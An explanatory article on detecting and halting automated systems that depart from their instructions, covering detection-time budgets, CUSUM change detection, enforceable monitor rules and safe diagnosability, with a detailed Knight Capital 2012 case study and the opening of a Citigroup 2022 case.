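# Detecting when an automated system departs from its instructions in time to stop it

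## What counts as a divergence, and how much time there is to act

An automated system carries out instructions without a person approving each step. A trading program sends orders to an exchange, a flight computer moves an aircraft's control surfaces, and an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks using tools such as a command line, a browser or a payment service) edits files and makes purchases. Such systems sometimes depart from their instructions, and they can continue to do so for some time. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital sent unintended orders to the market for 45 minutes. The harm depends largely on how soon someone or something detects the departure, and on whether stopping the system still helps at that point.

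Engineers, financial regulators and computer scientists have each worked on this problem, mostly separately and using different terms. Three definitions cover all of their cases. The *authorised instruction* is what people have told and permitted the system to do, through an order, a task description, a plan or a rule. The *executed action* is what the system does to the world outside it, such as sending an order, moving a control surface or deleting a file. A *divergence* is a difference between the two.

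### Three gaps and the evidence for each

A divergence in this strict sense is only one way an outcome can differ from what a person wanted. The person may also give the wrong instruction, or a correct action may have effects nobody expected. Detecting each of these problems takes different evidence, so a monitor built for one can miss the others.

An instruction can differ from what the person meant. If a warehouse manager means to order 100 pallets but types 1,000, the ordering system will carry out the order exactly as typed, so comparing the order with the delivery won't reveal the mistake. A plausibility limit can reveal it by setting a bound based on what is normal for that kind of instruction, such as a maximum quantity, a maximum change from the last price, or a maximum number of files in one deletion. The limit is a crude substitute for knowing what the manager meant, since it lets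 through a mistaken order for 110 pallets and stops an intended order for 1,000.

The same gap can appear when someone turns an intention into a formal rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider discusses a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The rule matches the intention only if its definition of "send" covers every way the program can send a message, some of which may be deep inside the system. If the definition omits one, the program can leak the file without breaking the rule. Schneider proposes deriving consequences from the formal rule, or running it on test scenarios, and looking for results that conflict with the original intention.

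A divergence in the strict sense is a mismatch between the instruction and the action. For example, a program sends the same order twice, writes to the wrong folder, or carries on after it has finished the task. Observers detect the mismatch by comparing the action with the instruction, and how precisely they can do this depends on how the instruction is worded. "Buy 500 shares at no more than 20 euros each" leaves little room for interpretation, but anyone checking "Clear out the old test data" must first decide which data count as old.

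The remaining gap is between an action carried out exactly as instructed and its effects. For example, an irrigation controller runs the water for twenty minutes, as scheduled, and the field floods because the ground was already wet. Neither the schedule nor the controller's log shows a problem. Only measuring the effect, in this case with a soil moisture sensor, reveals it.

### The time budget

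Detecting a divergence is useful only while stopping the system still helps. The *intervention window* is the time between the start of a divergence and the point after which stopping the system no longer prevents a given harm. One divergence usually has several windows, one for each harm it could cause. If a program sends a wrong payment every second, the window for stopping the first payment closes almost at once, while the window for saving the company may stay open for half an hour.

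Three things have to fit inside the window. The *detection delay* runs from the start of the divergence to the alarm that reports it. Then comes the time to decide, in which somebody reads the alarm, judges whether it is real and finds a person with the authority to act. Last is the time for the stop to take effect, including whatever the system has already set in motion. In short:

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{stop}} < T_{\text{window}}$$

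Car makers work with the same inequality. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, calls the time available the *fault tolerant time interval*. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) explains that this is the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event. The vehicle's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react to it within that time. A safety manual from the chip maker Texas Instruments likens the interval to the "process safety time" of IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and states that the frequency of checks has to suit the interval. If a self-test runs every 100 milliseconds, a fault that occurs just after one test can go undetected for almost 100 milliseconds. If the hazard can follow within 80 milliseconds, the test cannot reliably protect against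 it, however accurate the test is.

The reaction needs the same scrutiny as the detection. The trade publication eeNews Europe points out that the order in which a processor schedules its tasks can delay the reaction, and that engineers have to prove that the reaction ends before the hazardous event. That proof needs a figure for the window, which is often the least certain number in the calculation. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* reports that car industry practice identifies the moment of a fault definitively but relies on subjective judgement for the moment the hazard begins. There is little reason to expect better figures in fields with a shorter tradition of measuring them, so it is not safe for the detection and reaction times together to only just fit the estimated window.

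The time available also determines whether a person can take part in the decision. Nobody can read an alarm, judge it and respond within two seconds, so for a window that short the operator has to authorise an automatic halt in advance. If the window is an hour, a person can decide, provided the alarm reaches someone who is authorised to act on it.

### Means of detection and response

A *pre-action check* avoids much of the time problem because it tests a proposed action before it takes effect and can refuse it. The limits in such a check are either *hard blocks*, which the operator cannot override, or *soft blocks*, which the operator can. Choosing between them means judging who is more likely to be wrong, the person who set the limit or the operator.

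*Real-time monitoring* means watching a system's actions as they happen, by people, software or both. *Reconciliation* means comparing an independent record of what the system did with the record of what people ordered. A bank may reconcile once a day and a trading firm every few seconds. The worst-case detection delay is at least as long as the interval between comparisons.

After an alarm, the operator can use a *kill switch*, a means of halting the system or cutting off its access to the world with one command. Where a complete halt would be dangerous, as in an aircraft in flight, the alternative is *isolation*, which removes one faulty part from use while the rest of the system keeps working. Both aim for a *safe state*, a condition in which a halted system does no further harm. A lorry parked off the road is in a safe state, but a trading program that halts while holding a large unwanted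 position is not, because the position can still lose money.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes similar tools for AI agents. The report, by researchers from companies, universities and civil society, uses the term "real-time failure detection" for automated monitoring that flags anomalies as an agent works, then halts the agent or passes the matter to a person. According to the report, the need for such monitoring depends on the stakes of the agent's actions, whether they can be reversed, and the agent's "affordances", such as a lasting memory or the freedom to choose and combine its own tools. Its examples of irreversible actions are financial transfers, deletions and sent messages. These can only be stopped before they take effect, so a check beforehand is more useful than even the fastest alarm afterwards. The report recommends checks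 before actions, during execution and across several steps, because no single control catches every kind of failure.

All of these means depend on a record of what the system is doing, and a monitor needs a record that the watched system does not produce. A program's log typically lists the commands the program issued, so a command that never took effect looks the same in the log as one that did, and a fault that corrupts the program's count of its orders will corrupt the logged count too. Schneider sets a stricter requirement: the monitor's input must correspond correctly and completely to what the system really does, and the system must be unable to write to the monitor's memory, because a faulty or hostile program could otherwise disable the monitor. An exchange's list of completed trades, a bank statement, a pressure gauge and a log kept at the edge of a computer network can serve as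 independent records, so long as the watched system cannot alter them.

### The price of a quick alarm

Some divergences are visible in a single observation, such as a payment to an account that is not on the approved list. Others appear only as a slight shift in a stream of ordinary values, such as when a pump draws a little more current than usual or a program cancels a few more of its orders. Any one of those values could come from a healthy system, so a monitor that reacts to the first odd one will raise many *false alarms* (alarms raised while the system is following its instructions). Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but lengthens the detection delay.

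Statisticians have studied this trade since the early days of industrial quality control. The standard tool is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which Page proposed in 1954. It keeps a running score of the evidence for a change:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\ S_{t-1} + \log\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}\right), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

Here $x_t$ is the $t$-th observation, and $S_t$ is the score after it. $f_0$ gives the probability (or, for continuous measurements, the probability density) of each possible value while the system follows its instruction, and $f_1$ gives the corresponding probability or density once the system has diverged. The test raises an alarm as soon as $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. The logarithm is natural, so evidence is measured in *nats*.

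An observation that is twice as probable under $f_1$ as under $f_0$ adds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, to the score, and one that is half as probable subtracts the same amount. The average contribution is negative while the system is healthy and positive after a divergence (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*). Without the floor at zero, a month of good behavior would leave the score deeply negative, and evidence of a new divergence would have to offset all of that before the alarm could sound.

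Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, gave the first general rule for choosing the threshold $h$, and Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, reconstruct his reasoning. Suppose a test starts at one fixed moment and adds up the evidence from there without ever resetting. On healthy data, the probability that its total ever reaches $h$ is at most $e^{-h}$. CUSUM is equivalent to starting such a test at every observation and sounding the alarm when any of them reaches $h$. Lorden proved that the average time to a false alarm is then at least $e^{h}$ observations. Setting $h = \log\gamma$ therefore ensures that a healthy system produces an average of at least $\gamma$ observations before a false alarm.

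The delay follows from the slope of the score. Let $I$ be the average evidence per observation once the divergence has begun:

$$I = \int f_1(x)\,\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\,dx$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler information number, a measure of how easily data can tell $f_1$ from $f_0$. A score that climbs by $I$ per observation needs about $h/I$ observations to reach the threshold, so

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log\gamma}{I}$$

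Lorden also showed that no other procedure with the same protection against false alarms does better than this in the worst case, to a first approximation that improves as $\gamma$ grows. The worst case is taken over every possible starting time of the change and every possible run of data before it. Fifteen years later, Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for any $\gamma$, if the threshold makes the average time to a false alarm exactly $\gamma$ observations.

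Suppose each observation after the divergence carries 0.5 nats of evidence on average, as happens when the mean of a normally distributed measurement shifts by one standard deviation. To allow one false alarm per 1,000 observations, the operator sets $h = \log 1000 \approx 6.9$, and the delay is about $6.9/0.5$, or 14 observations. One false alarm per million requires $h \approx 13.8$ and gives a delay of about 28 observations. If the system produces one observation per second, the first threshold gives a false alarm every 17 minutes and a delay of 14 seconds, while the second gives a false alarm every eleven or twelve days and a delay of 28 seconds. Most operators would choose the second threshold unless the window is shorter than half a minute.

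The trade-off is this favorable only because the evidence is strong. If the shift in the mean is only a tenth of a standard deviation, $I$ falls a hundredfold, to 0.005 nats, and the same two levels of protection require delays of roughly 1,400 and 2,800 observations. Xie and colleagues simulated a shift of this size and found it invisible in a plot of the data. With a threshold of only 2, far below 6.9, CUSUM detected the change in their simulated run after 60 observations, but with a threshold of 1 it raised a false alarm long before the change. They add that 60 observations take two months at one measurement a day and one second at sixty a second. Measuring more often can therefore shorten the delay without reducing protection per observation, provided that the extra measurements bring new evidence, but false alarms will also occur sooner in clock time.

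An older method, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm if the latest observation is extreme enough. Xie and colleagues report that it is the best choice for maximising the chance of catching a change at the very moment it occurs, but it discards the evidence from earlier observations. A plausibility limit on single orders works in much the same way, so it can stop one enormous mistake but will miss a long series of small ones.

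The figures of 14 and 28 depend on several assumptions: the observations are independent, they follow one fixed distribution before the change and another after it, the operator knows both distributions, and the change is abrupt and lasting. The formula is an approximation for large $\gamma$, and it gives an average, so a particular divergence may take longer to detect.

Researchers have relaxed some of these conditions. Lorden also treated the case in which the operator does not know $f_1$ exactly. The test then checks for a whole family of possible changes, and for a standard class of distributions its delay is still $\log\gamma/I$ to a first approximation. For observations that depend on one another, *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) cites a lower bound on the delay and a procedure that approaches it. Lorden's worst-case measure is pessimistic because it assumes the earlier observations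 that make detection slowest. Pollak proposed averaging over those histories instead, and *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) presents both measures as standard. Neither measure helps when the divergence closely resembles normal behaviour, by accident or by design, because the delay grows without limit as $I$ approaches zero.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce by halting

CUSUM works only if the departure leaves a trace in the data. For some rules, no finite amount of data could show a violation. Schneider studied which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees a system's steps one at a time and can act only by terminating the system when the next step would break the rule. Firewalls and the protective core of an operating system are monitors of this kind. Tools that analyse a program's code before it runs are not, because they have information about what the program might do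 later.

His argument begins with the limits of such a monitor. It observes only one run of the system, so the rule must be one that each run keeps or breaks regardless of other runs. It also cannot observe future steps. If the steps so far break the rule, the monitor must intervene then, even if a later step would have put things right, because the system might stop before reaching that step. And because the monitor must intervene at a definite moment, every forbidden run must be identifiable as forbidden after a finite number of steps. Computer scientists call rules that meet all of these conditions *safety properties*, which state that some specified bad thing never happens. A monitor of this kind cannot enforce any other rule. Basin et al. (2012) condense the finding into two conditions: the sequence of actions must be enough to judge compliance, and nothing bad may happen in any opening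 stretch of a compliant run.

To enforce the rule against sending messages after reading a file, a monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". The monitor checks each action before the system takes it. In the first state, it allows every action. When the system reads a file, the monitor moves to the second state, where it allows everything except sending a message. If the system tries to send one, the monitor terminates the system before the message leaves.

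A monitor cannot enforce a rule that every customer who pays must eventually receive the service, because the seller never definitely breaks it while the service could still arrive later. It can enforce a weaker rule that the seller does nothing after taking payment except deliver, but this still permits the seller to stop altogether. Rules against leaking information fail for a different reason. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on whether the message would have been different had the secret been different, and a monitor cannot determine that from a single run. Designers commonly respond with a stricter rule that is enforceable, such as a ban on all messages after any contact with the secret, but this also blocks harmless messages. Schneider notes that the extreme of this approach is a rule that forbids every action, which no system can break.

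Halting a system also cannot enforce a deadline measured in real time. "Nobody waits more than thirty seconds" is a safety property, because a violation is plain after thirty-one seconds. A monitor can detect that violation but cannot prevent it, because the clock keeps running after the system halts. If the designer counts the system's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce the rule, because a halted system takes no more steps. A monitor that could insert a missing action as well as halt the system could enforce some rules that a monitor that only halts cannot.

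### Detecting a fault before the forbidden action

Schneider's monitor observes every relevant step, but in a physical plant the decisive event is often hidden. For example, a valve may stick with no signal at that moment. Control engineers study such cases with *discrete-event systems*, models in which events move a system between separate states. Some events, such as orders and sensor readings, are observable, and the unobservable ones typically include the faults.

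In these models a fault is *diagnosable* if, within some fixed number of events after it occurs, the observations rule out every explanation in which it did not occur. This definition does not require the fault to be detected before it causes harm. Detection may come after ten events when the damage comes after two. Paoli and Lafortune (2005), in *Safe diagnosability for fault-tolerant supervision of discrete-event systems*, therefore added a condition. A system is *safely diagnosable* if it is diagnosable and no forbidden sequence of events has taken place by the time the observations first establish the fault.

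A small hydraulic system shows the difference. It is a simplified version of an example in Paoli, Sartini and Lafortune (2008), in *A fault tolerant architecture for supervisory control of discrete event systems*. A pump pushes fluid through a pipe with a valve, and a controller issues two orders in turn. "Open" opens the valve. "Run" pumps one batch of fluid and then shuts the valve again. The system has five states:

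1. The valve is shut and in working order, and the pump is off.
2. The valve is open and the pump is off.
3. The valve has stuck shut, and the controller has not yet ordered it to open.
4. The controller has ordered the valve to open, but it is still shut.
5. The pump has run against the shut valve.

A healthy system alternates between states 1 and 2. The valve can stick only while it is shut, and sticking moves the system from state 1 to state 3 without any signal. From there the usual orders lead to state 4 and then to state 5. Once the valve has stuck, the action "run" is forbidden.

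Two versions of the system differ only in when the controller receives a pressure sensor reading. In version A, a reading arrives after every "open" order, before the pump runs. In version B, a reading arrives only while the pump is running.

| Event | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| The valve sticks (state 3) | No signal | No signal |
| "Open" (state 4) | High pressure: the valve must have stuck | No reading: states 2 and 4 look alike |
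| "Run" (state 5) | The controller can withhold the order | High pressure: the fault is now certain, and the pump has already run |

Both versions are diagnosable, version A after one event following the fault and version B after two. Only version A is safely diagnosable, because in version B the forbidden action itself produces the evidence.

Timely detection does not guarantee a timely stop. Suppose version A had a timer that started the pump automatically after each "open" order, and the controller could not block it. The high reading would still arrive before the damage, but nobody could use it to prevent the damage. Safe diagnosability only places the alarm inside the time budget's window, so Paoli and colleagues introduced a further property, *safe controllability*. It requires at least one event between the detection and the forbidden action that the controller can block. Both properties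 concern the order of events, not how many seconds pass between them, so an engineer who has established them still has to check that the blocking order arrives in time.

These guarantees apply to the real system only as far as the model matches it. If a real valve could also slam shut after the reading and before the pump starts, version A would fail too. Later research has extended the definitions to less idealized conditions. *Safe Diagnosability of Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* (Liu and Qiu, 2008) attaches probabilities to the events. *Coordination and Control of Distributed Discrete Event Systems under Actuator and Sensor Faults* (2017) applies the same two requirements, early detection and an event that can still be blocked, to faults in the sensor. *Decentralized Diagnosis of Event-Driven Systems for Safely Reacting to Failures* covers systems in which several monitors each see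 only some of the events, and requires at least one monitor to detect the fault before the system violates its safety specification.

Engineers can test a model for these properties before switching the system on, and a failed test is a reason to change the design. *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025) treats such a change as necessary before deployment whenever a plant is not diagnosable. Version B needs only an added pressure reading before the pump starts. Better analysis of the existing readings would not help, because states 2 and 4 look the same until the pump runs.

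## Knight Capital, 1 August 2012: 45 minutes of unintended orders

Knight Capital, based in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, partly on its own account and partly for customers such as the retail brokers TD Ameritrade and E-Trade. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its systems sent millions of orders to the market over about 45 minutes while filling 212 small orders from retail customers. These resulted in more than 4 million completed trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

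The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), settled its case against the firm. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of their access to exchanges. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, and no court tested them. Press reports from the week of the incident are consistent with the findings on the main events and add what people outside Knight saw.

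### A router without a working share count

The system at fault was an automated order router called SMARS. Other parts of Knight's trading platform sent it *parent orders*, each for the full number of shares to buy or sell. The router then sent one or more *child orders* to exchanges and other venues, depending on how many shares were available there. For example, if a parent order is to buy 1,000 shares and one venue has 300 on offer, the router can send that venue a child order for 300 and send orders for the other 700 elsewhere. The parent order is the authorised instruction, and the child orders are the actions the router takes to carry it out. The router needs a running count of the shares already traded so that it stops sending child orders once the parent order is filled.

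An old function of the router, called Power Peg, once had such a count. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. The move disabled Power Peg's count, so Power Peg would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete. Nobody tested Power Peg after the move. The defect did no harm for seven years because no order activated Power Peg.

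In the summer of 2012, Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) program for retail orders, due to start on 1 August. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting sent with an order) that had previously activated Power Peg. Knight intended to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that "yes" would activate only the new function. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody checked it. As a result, the same flag activated the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

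When the market opened at 9:30, the seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth rapidly sent child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. On average, each of the 212 parent orders led to nearly 19,000 executions totaling almost 1.9 million shares.

Knight had several controls against erroneous orders in the systems before the router, but checks on the instructions could not have caught this fault because the customers' orders were correct. A limit on the size of single child orders would probably have missed it too, since the average execution was for only about 100 shares. The error was in the number of child orders and their relation to the parent orders, and Knight had no control that measured either.

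### The signals in order of time

Knight had an earlier warning that its systems could trade in error. In October 2011, it ran a weekend disaster recovery test with test data. One trading desk's system was still using those data to produce price quotes when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after an execution, and added a check of the test data to a list. According to the SEC, Knight did not consider more broadly whether its controls would stop erroneous orders that came from other systems or had other causes.

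The first signal on 1 August came at about 8:01. As the router processed customer orders for pre-market trading, an internal system produced e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of Knight staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived.

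This was the best opportunity of the day, because taking the eighth server out of use at 8:30 would have prevented all the unintended trading. The SEC found that a procedure for including these messages in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the event. It did not report how many similar e-mails staff received on a normal day, so it is hard to judge how easily a person would have noticed these 97. Software could have found them, for example by searching error messages for the names of functions that Knight no longer used. Nobody used the e-mails after the market opened either, although they named the function that was producing the orders.

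Once trading began, another part of Knight's order handling system correctly recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it had no connection to pass that information to SMARS, the router, which kept sending new child orders for them. Knight therefore had evidence of the problem, but it was split between the two systems.

The router did have a pre-action check on prices, which capped the price of a parent order, and so of its child orders, at 9.5% beyond the best market price when the parent order arrived. The 212 orders were exempt from the cap because Knight had received them before the opening for the exchange's opening auction. Even if the cap had applied, it would not have limited the number of surplus orders at ordinary prices.

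Price checks at the exchanges only partly worked. Circuit breakers, which halt trading in a stock after a large price move, stopped trading in some stocks, according to SEC chairman Mary Schapiro, whose statement is reported in CMS's *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue* (2012). But the SEC later counted only 37 of 154 stocks whose price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

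Meanwhile, unwanted shares were accumulating in an account that Knight called the 33 Account. It temporarily held several types of position, including those from executions that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any parent order. Once the router had completed a parent order, every further execution for it was unmatched in this way. The account was therefore an unplanned form of reconciliation, since it collected trades that no one had ordered.

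Knight had set a $2 million limit on the gross position in its 33 Account, meaning purchases and short sales added together rather than offset. It had not linked the limit to any automatic control, so the router kept sending orders after the account exceeded it. Knight's position limits for some trading groups also left out orders already in the market but not yet executed. Because the 33 Account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell which system was producing the new ones.

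Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. They were using PMON, Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, which displayed positions after trades had taken place. It had no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display limits, so anyone looking at the 33 Account had to remember that its limit was $2 million. PMON also lagged when trading was heavy, and its reports that morning were inaccurate. Staff could see cause for alarm, but they had little help from PMON in judging how serious the problem was, and it could not stop the orders.

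People outside Knight could also see the problem. *Nanex* (2012), a post quoting the market data firm of that name, reports that the firm's monitoring software raised alarms on hundreds of stocks from the opening onwards, and that several stocks traded more than 100 times a second. Those alarms could show that trading was abnormal, but trade data do not usually identify the firm responsible. The NYSE was better placed to identify the source. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, reports its chief executive's statement that the exchange contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening. The article also reports that some Knight employees had sent alarmed messages to their managers. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), put the exchange's call at about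 9:35, citing unnamed people familiar with the events.

Knight therefore took at most about five minutes to detect the problem, and senior staff had seen the growing positions before then. The firm spent about 40 of the 45 minutes deciding what to do and getting it to take effect.

### Repairs with the router still connected

Knight relied mainly on its technology team, which tried to find and fix the fault while the router kept trading. Traders and their supervisors struggled to find the problem, according to the *Journal*'s sources, and the NYSE called several times before deciding to shut the firm off.

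Staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by uninstalling the new code from the seven servers that had it. It was reasonable to suspect the new code, since it was in its first morning of use and returning to the previous version is a common response to a failed update. But the new code was working correctly, and it was the only thing that made the reused flag safe. Orders continued to arrive with the flag set to "yes", which activated Power Peg on any server without the new code, so a fault that had affected one server could now occur on all eight.

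Trading volume roughly shows how the problem developed. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues compared each minute's trading in all NYSE stocks with the average of the previous seven days. Volume was 12% above the average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. It peaked at 9:58 at six times the usual level, then fell sharply and was close to normal by 10:15. The SEC does not say when the uninstallation took place, so it is unknown how much it contributed to the rise.

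If Knight had identified the eighth server early on, isolating it would have been enough, since the other seven were working properly. After the uninstallation, there was no longer a single faulty server to remove. To disconnect the whole router, staff needed to know only that its output was wrong, without knowing the cause.

The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures for responding to serious incidents, no procedure for halting the router when its own output was abnormal, and no clear guidance for technology staff on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. An engineer who wanted to disconnect the router would have had to interrupt customers' trading on their own judgement or find a manager willing to do so, while unwanted trades continued at about 1,500 a second.

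Knight's business also made stopping harder than it would have been for some competitors. Knight was a *market maker*, a firm that stands ready to buy from sellers and sell to buyers. Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012) explains that market makers have to stay open unless there is a major error, whereas other fast traders can withdraw as soon as they sense trouble. This is a good reason to define a "major error" in advance, but it is a weaker explanation for the delay, because Knight did not have to stop all its trading. The router handled roughly 1% or more of US share trading and the whole firm about 10%, so most of Knight's normal volume did not depend on the router.

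Traders at other firms were surprised that nobody had used a kill switch. David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed trading firm until the previous year, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a minute or two of unintended orders would have surprised him. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies of one of its trading groups, which took effect when results passed a set limit, but it had not applied anything similar to the router.

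After the event, regulators and exchanges discussed kill switches that would let the market cut off a firm. Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, objected that such a switch might stop all of a firm's trading when only one area was faulty. IEEE Spectrum's *"Knuckleheads" in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims* replied that Knight had had no effective switch of its own, and that a market switch might have greatly reduced its losses. Joyce's objection is a good reason to give each system its own switch, but a weak argument against keeping a market switch in reserve for a firm that fails to use its own. City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013) reported that Knight's successor, KCG Holdings, had told clients it had introduced automatic shutdowns at set thresholds, automated alerts and an emergency response centre.

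### Comparing orders out with orders in

The SEC names one control that would have addressed the fault directly, a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. It does not prescribe a design. In the simple version below, $Q$ is the number of shares in a parent order, $F$ is the number already traded for it, and $O$ is the number in child orders still open at trading venues.

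1. When a parent order enters the router, record $Q$ and set $F$ and $O$ to zero.
2. Before a child order for $q$ shares leaves, look up its parent order. If there is none, refuse the child order and go to step 5.
3. Test whether $F + O + q \le Q$. If so, add $q$ to $O$ and release the child order. If not, refuse it and go to step 5.
4. When a venue reports a trade of $n$ shares, subtract $n$ from $O$ and add it to $F$. When a venue confirms that it has cancelled or rejected an order, subtract the remaining shares from $O$.
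5. Disconnect the router from the market and alert the person on duty.

Suppose a parent order is for 1,000 shares and Power Peg sends child orders of 100 shares each. The first ten pass the test. For the eleventh, $F + O$ is already 1,000 whether or not the venues have completed the earlier trades, so the test fails. The control refuses the order and disconnects the router before Knight acquires any surplus shares. Disconnecting the router may delay a few customers' trades.

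The control has to keep its own count, taking $Q$ from the system that sends parent orders to the router and $F$ from the venues' reports. Step 4 waits for the venue to confirm a cancellation because the venue may fill the order before the cancellation request arrives.

A strict version would raise false alarms if a router deliberately sent the same order to several venues and cancelled the surplus once one of them had filled it. To avoid this, the firm could allow child orders to add up to two or three times the parent order. Knight's customers' orders were small and the router traded almost 1.9 million shares for each of them, so even a limit of ten times the parent order would almost certainly have stopped it. A long run of child orders for a completed parent order has hardly any innocent explanation, so an alarm based on one can be quick with little loss of reliability.

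A firm that does not want to delay its orders could run the same comparison once a second alongside the router and disconnect the router after a mismatch, but some unwanted trades would go through first.

Neither version covers errors in the parent orders. If a faulty system upstream sent the router the same parent order a thousand times, the router's output would still match its input. The comparison would not have caught the October 2011 error either, since that came from wrong data. Knight also needed a limit on its total position, linked to order entry, and the SEC faulted it for lacking one.

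### Loss against delay

When the router stopped, Knight held unwanted long positions (shares it had bought) of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks. It also had short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, where it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. The total is $6.65 billion, so the average rate of growth was

$$\frac{\$6.65\ \text{billion}}{45\ \text{minutes}} \approx \$148\ \text{million per minute} \approx \$2.5\ \text{million per second}$$

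At that rate, the 33 Account would have passed its $2 million limit in about 0.8 seconds. That is too fast for a person watching PMON to respond, but an automatic control could have acted on the limit.

The average does not reflect the slow start. Trading was only 12% above normal in the first minute and peaked at six times normal at 9:58, so the excess in the first minute was about a fortieth of the excess at the peak. Even if positions at first grew at a fortieth of the average rate, the account would have reached $2 million in a little over half a minute. The calculation also ignores whatever the account already held that morning. It counts only the positions left at the end, so it omits shares that Knight bought and sold again within the 45 minutes, which may also have lost money.

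The final loss of about $460 million was 7 cents per dollar of the final positions. The table uses this figure to estimate what an earlier halt would have saved, assuming that positions grew at a constant rate. In the third column, every dollar of position costs the same 7 cents. In the fourth, the cost per dollar is assumed to rise in proportion to the total position, because larger purchases push prices further and are harder to sell again, so the loss grows with the square of the delay.

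| Router halted after | Unwanted positions | Loss at a constant 7 cents per dollar | Loss if the cost per dollar rises with the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $170,000 | Under $100 |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million | $0.2 million |
| 5 minutes (9:35) | $739 million | $51 million | $6 million |
| 28 minutes (9:58) | $4.1 billion | $286 million | $178 million |
| 45 minutes (10:15) | $6.65 billion | $460 million | $460 million |

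The third column corresponds to the figure of $10 million a minute in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012). Both columns are illustrations, and the slow start suggests that the true losses would have been smaller than either column shows if trading had been halted early. Under both assumptions, about nine-tenths or more of the loss was still avoidable when the exchange called at about 9:35.

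Knight was still at risk after it halted the router, because its loss was not final until it had closed the positions. Most of the trades stood. According to Rexrode's *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* (2012), the NYSE cancelled trades in only six stocks with very wide price swings. One of them, Wizzard Software, had risen above $14 after closing at $3.50 the day before.

Knight's own orders had moved prices against it. Collin-Dufresne, Bogousslavsky and Saglam (2021) found in *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs* that stocks in which the firm built large long positions rose by about 4% during the event, those with large short positions fell by about 4%, and prices took a day to return. Knight had therefore bought shares at inflated prices and sold others too cheaply. While the orders continued, market prices would have made the positions look better than they were. An automatic shutdown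 based on losses at current prices, like the one Knight had for one trading group, might therefore have responded late, a weakness that a limit on position size does not have.

Goldman Sachs agreed to buy Knight's accumulated shares at a discount. On 2 August, Knight Capital (2012) announced that it had traded out of the entire position at a pre-tax loss of about $440 million. In its later results for the quarter, Knight Capital (2012) reported trading losses of $457.6 million, or $461.1 million with related costs, which is why two figures are in circulation. A 4% price movement on positions of $6.65 billion comes to about $270 million, so the discount and the cost of buying and selling within the same stocks probably made up much of the rest.

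The loss exceeded Knight's $289 million revenue for the previous quarter. In a filing quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems After August 1* (2012), Knight acknowledged that there had been substantial doubt about its ability to continue in business. On 6 August it raised $400 million by selling a group of investors preferred shares convertible into about 73% of its common stock.

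## Citigroup, 2 May 2022: alarms that were overridden or not passed on

Almost ten years after Knight Capital's router sent orders that nobody had given it, a Citigroup trader typed a number into the wrong field, and a trading algorithm correctly followed the mistaken instructions and sold $1.4 billion of European shares. Citigroup had many more controls than Knight, and they produced well over a thousand warnings, but none led anyone to stop the sales. The trader discovered the mistake about eleven minutes later, while checking something else.

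The fullest accounts are the *Final Notices* (2024) from two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The FCA supervises conduct in financial markets, and the PRA, part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA fined Citigroup's London broker £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling. The firm did not dispute the findings, according to an FCA announcement (2024). The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), one of whose members advised the PRA, describes the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

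### A quantity in place of a value

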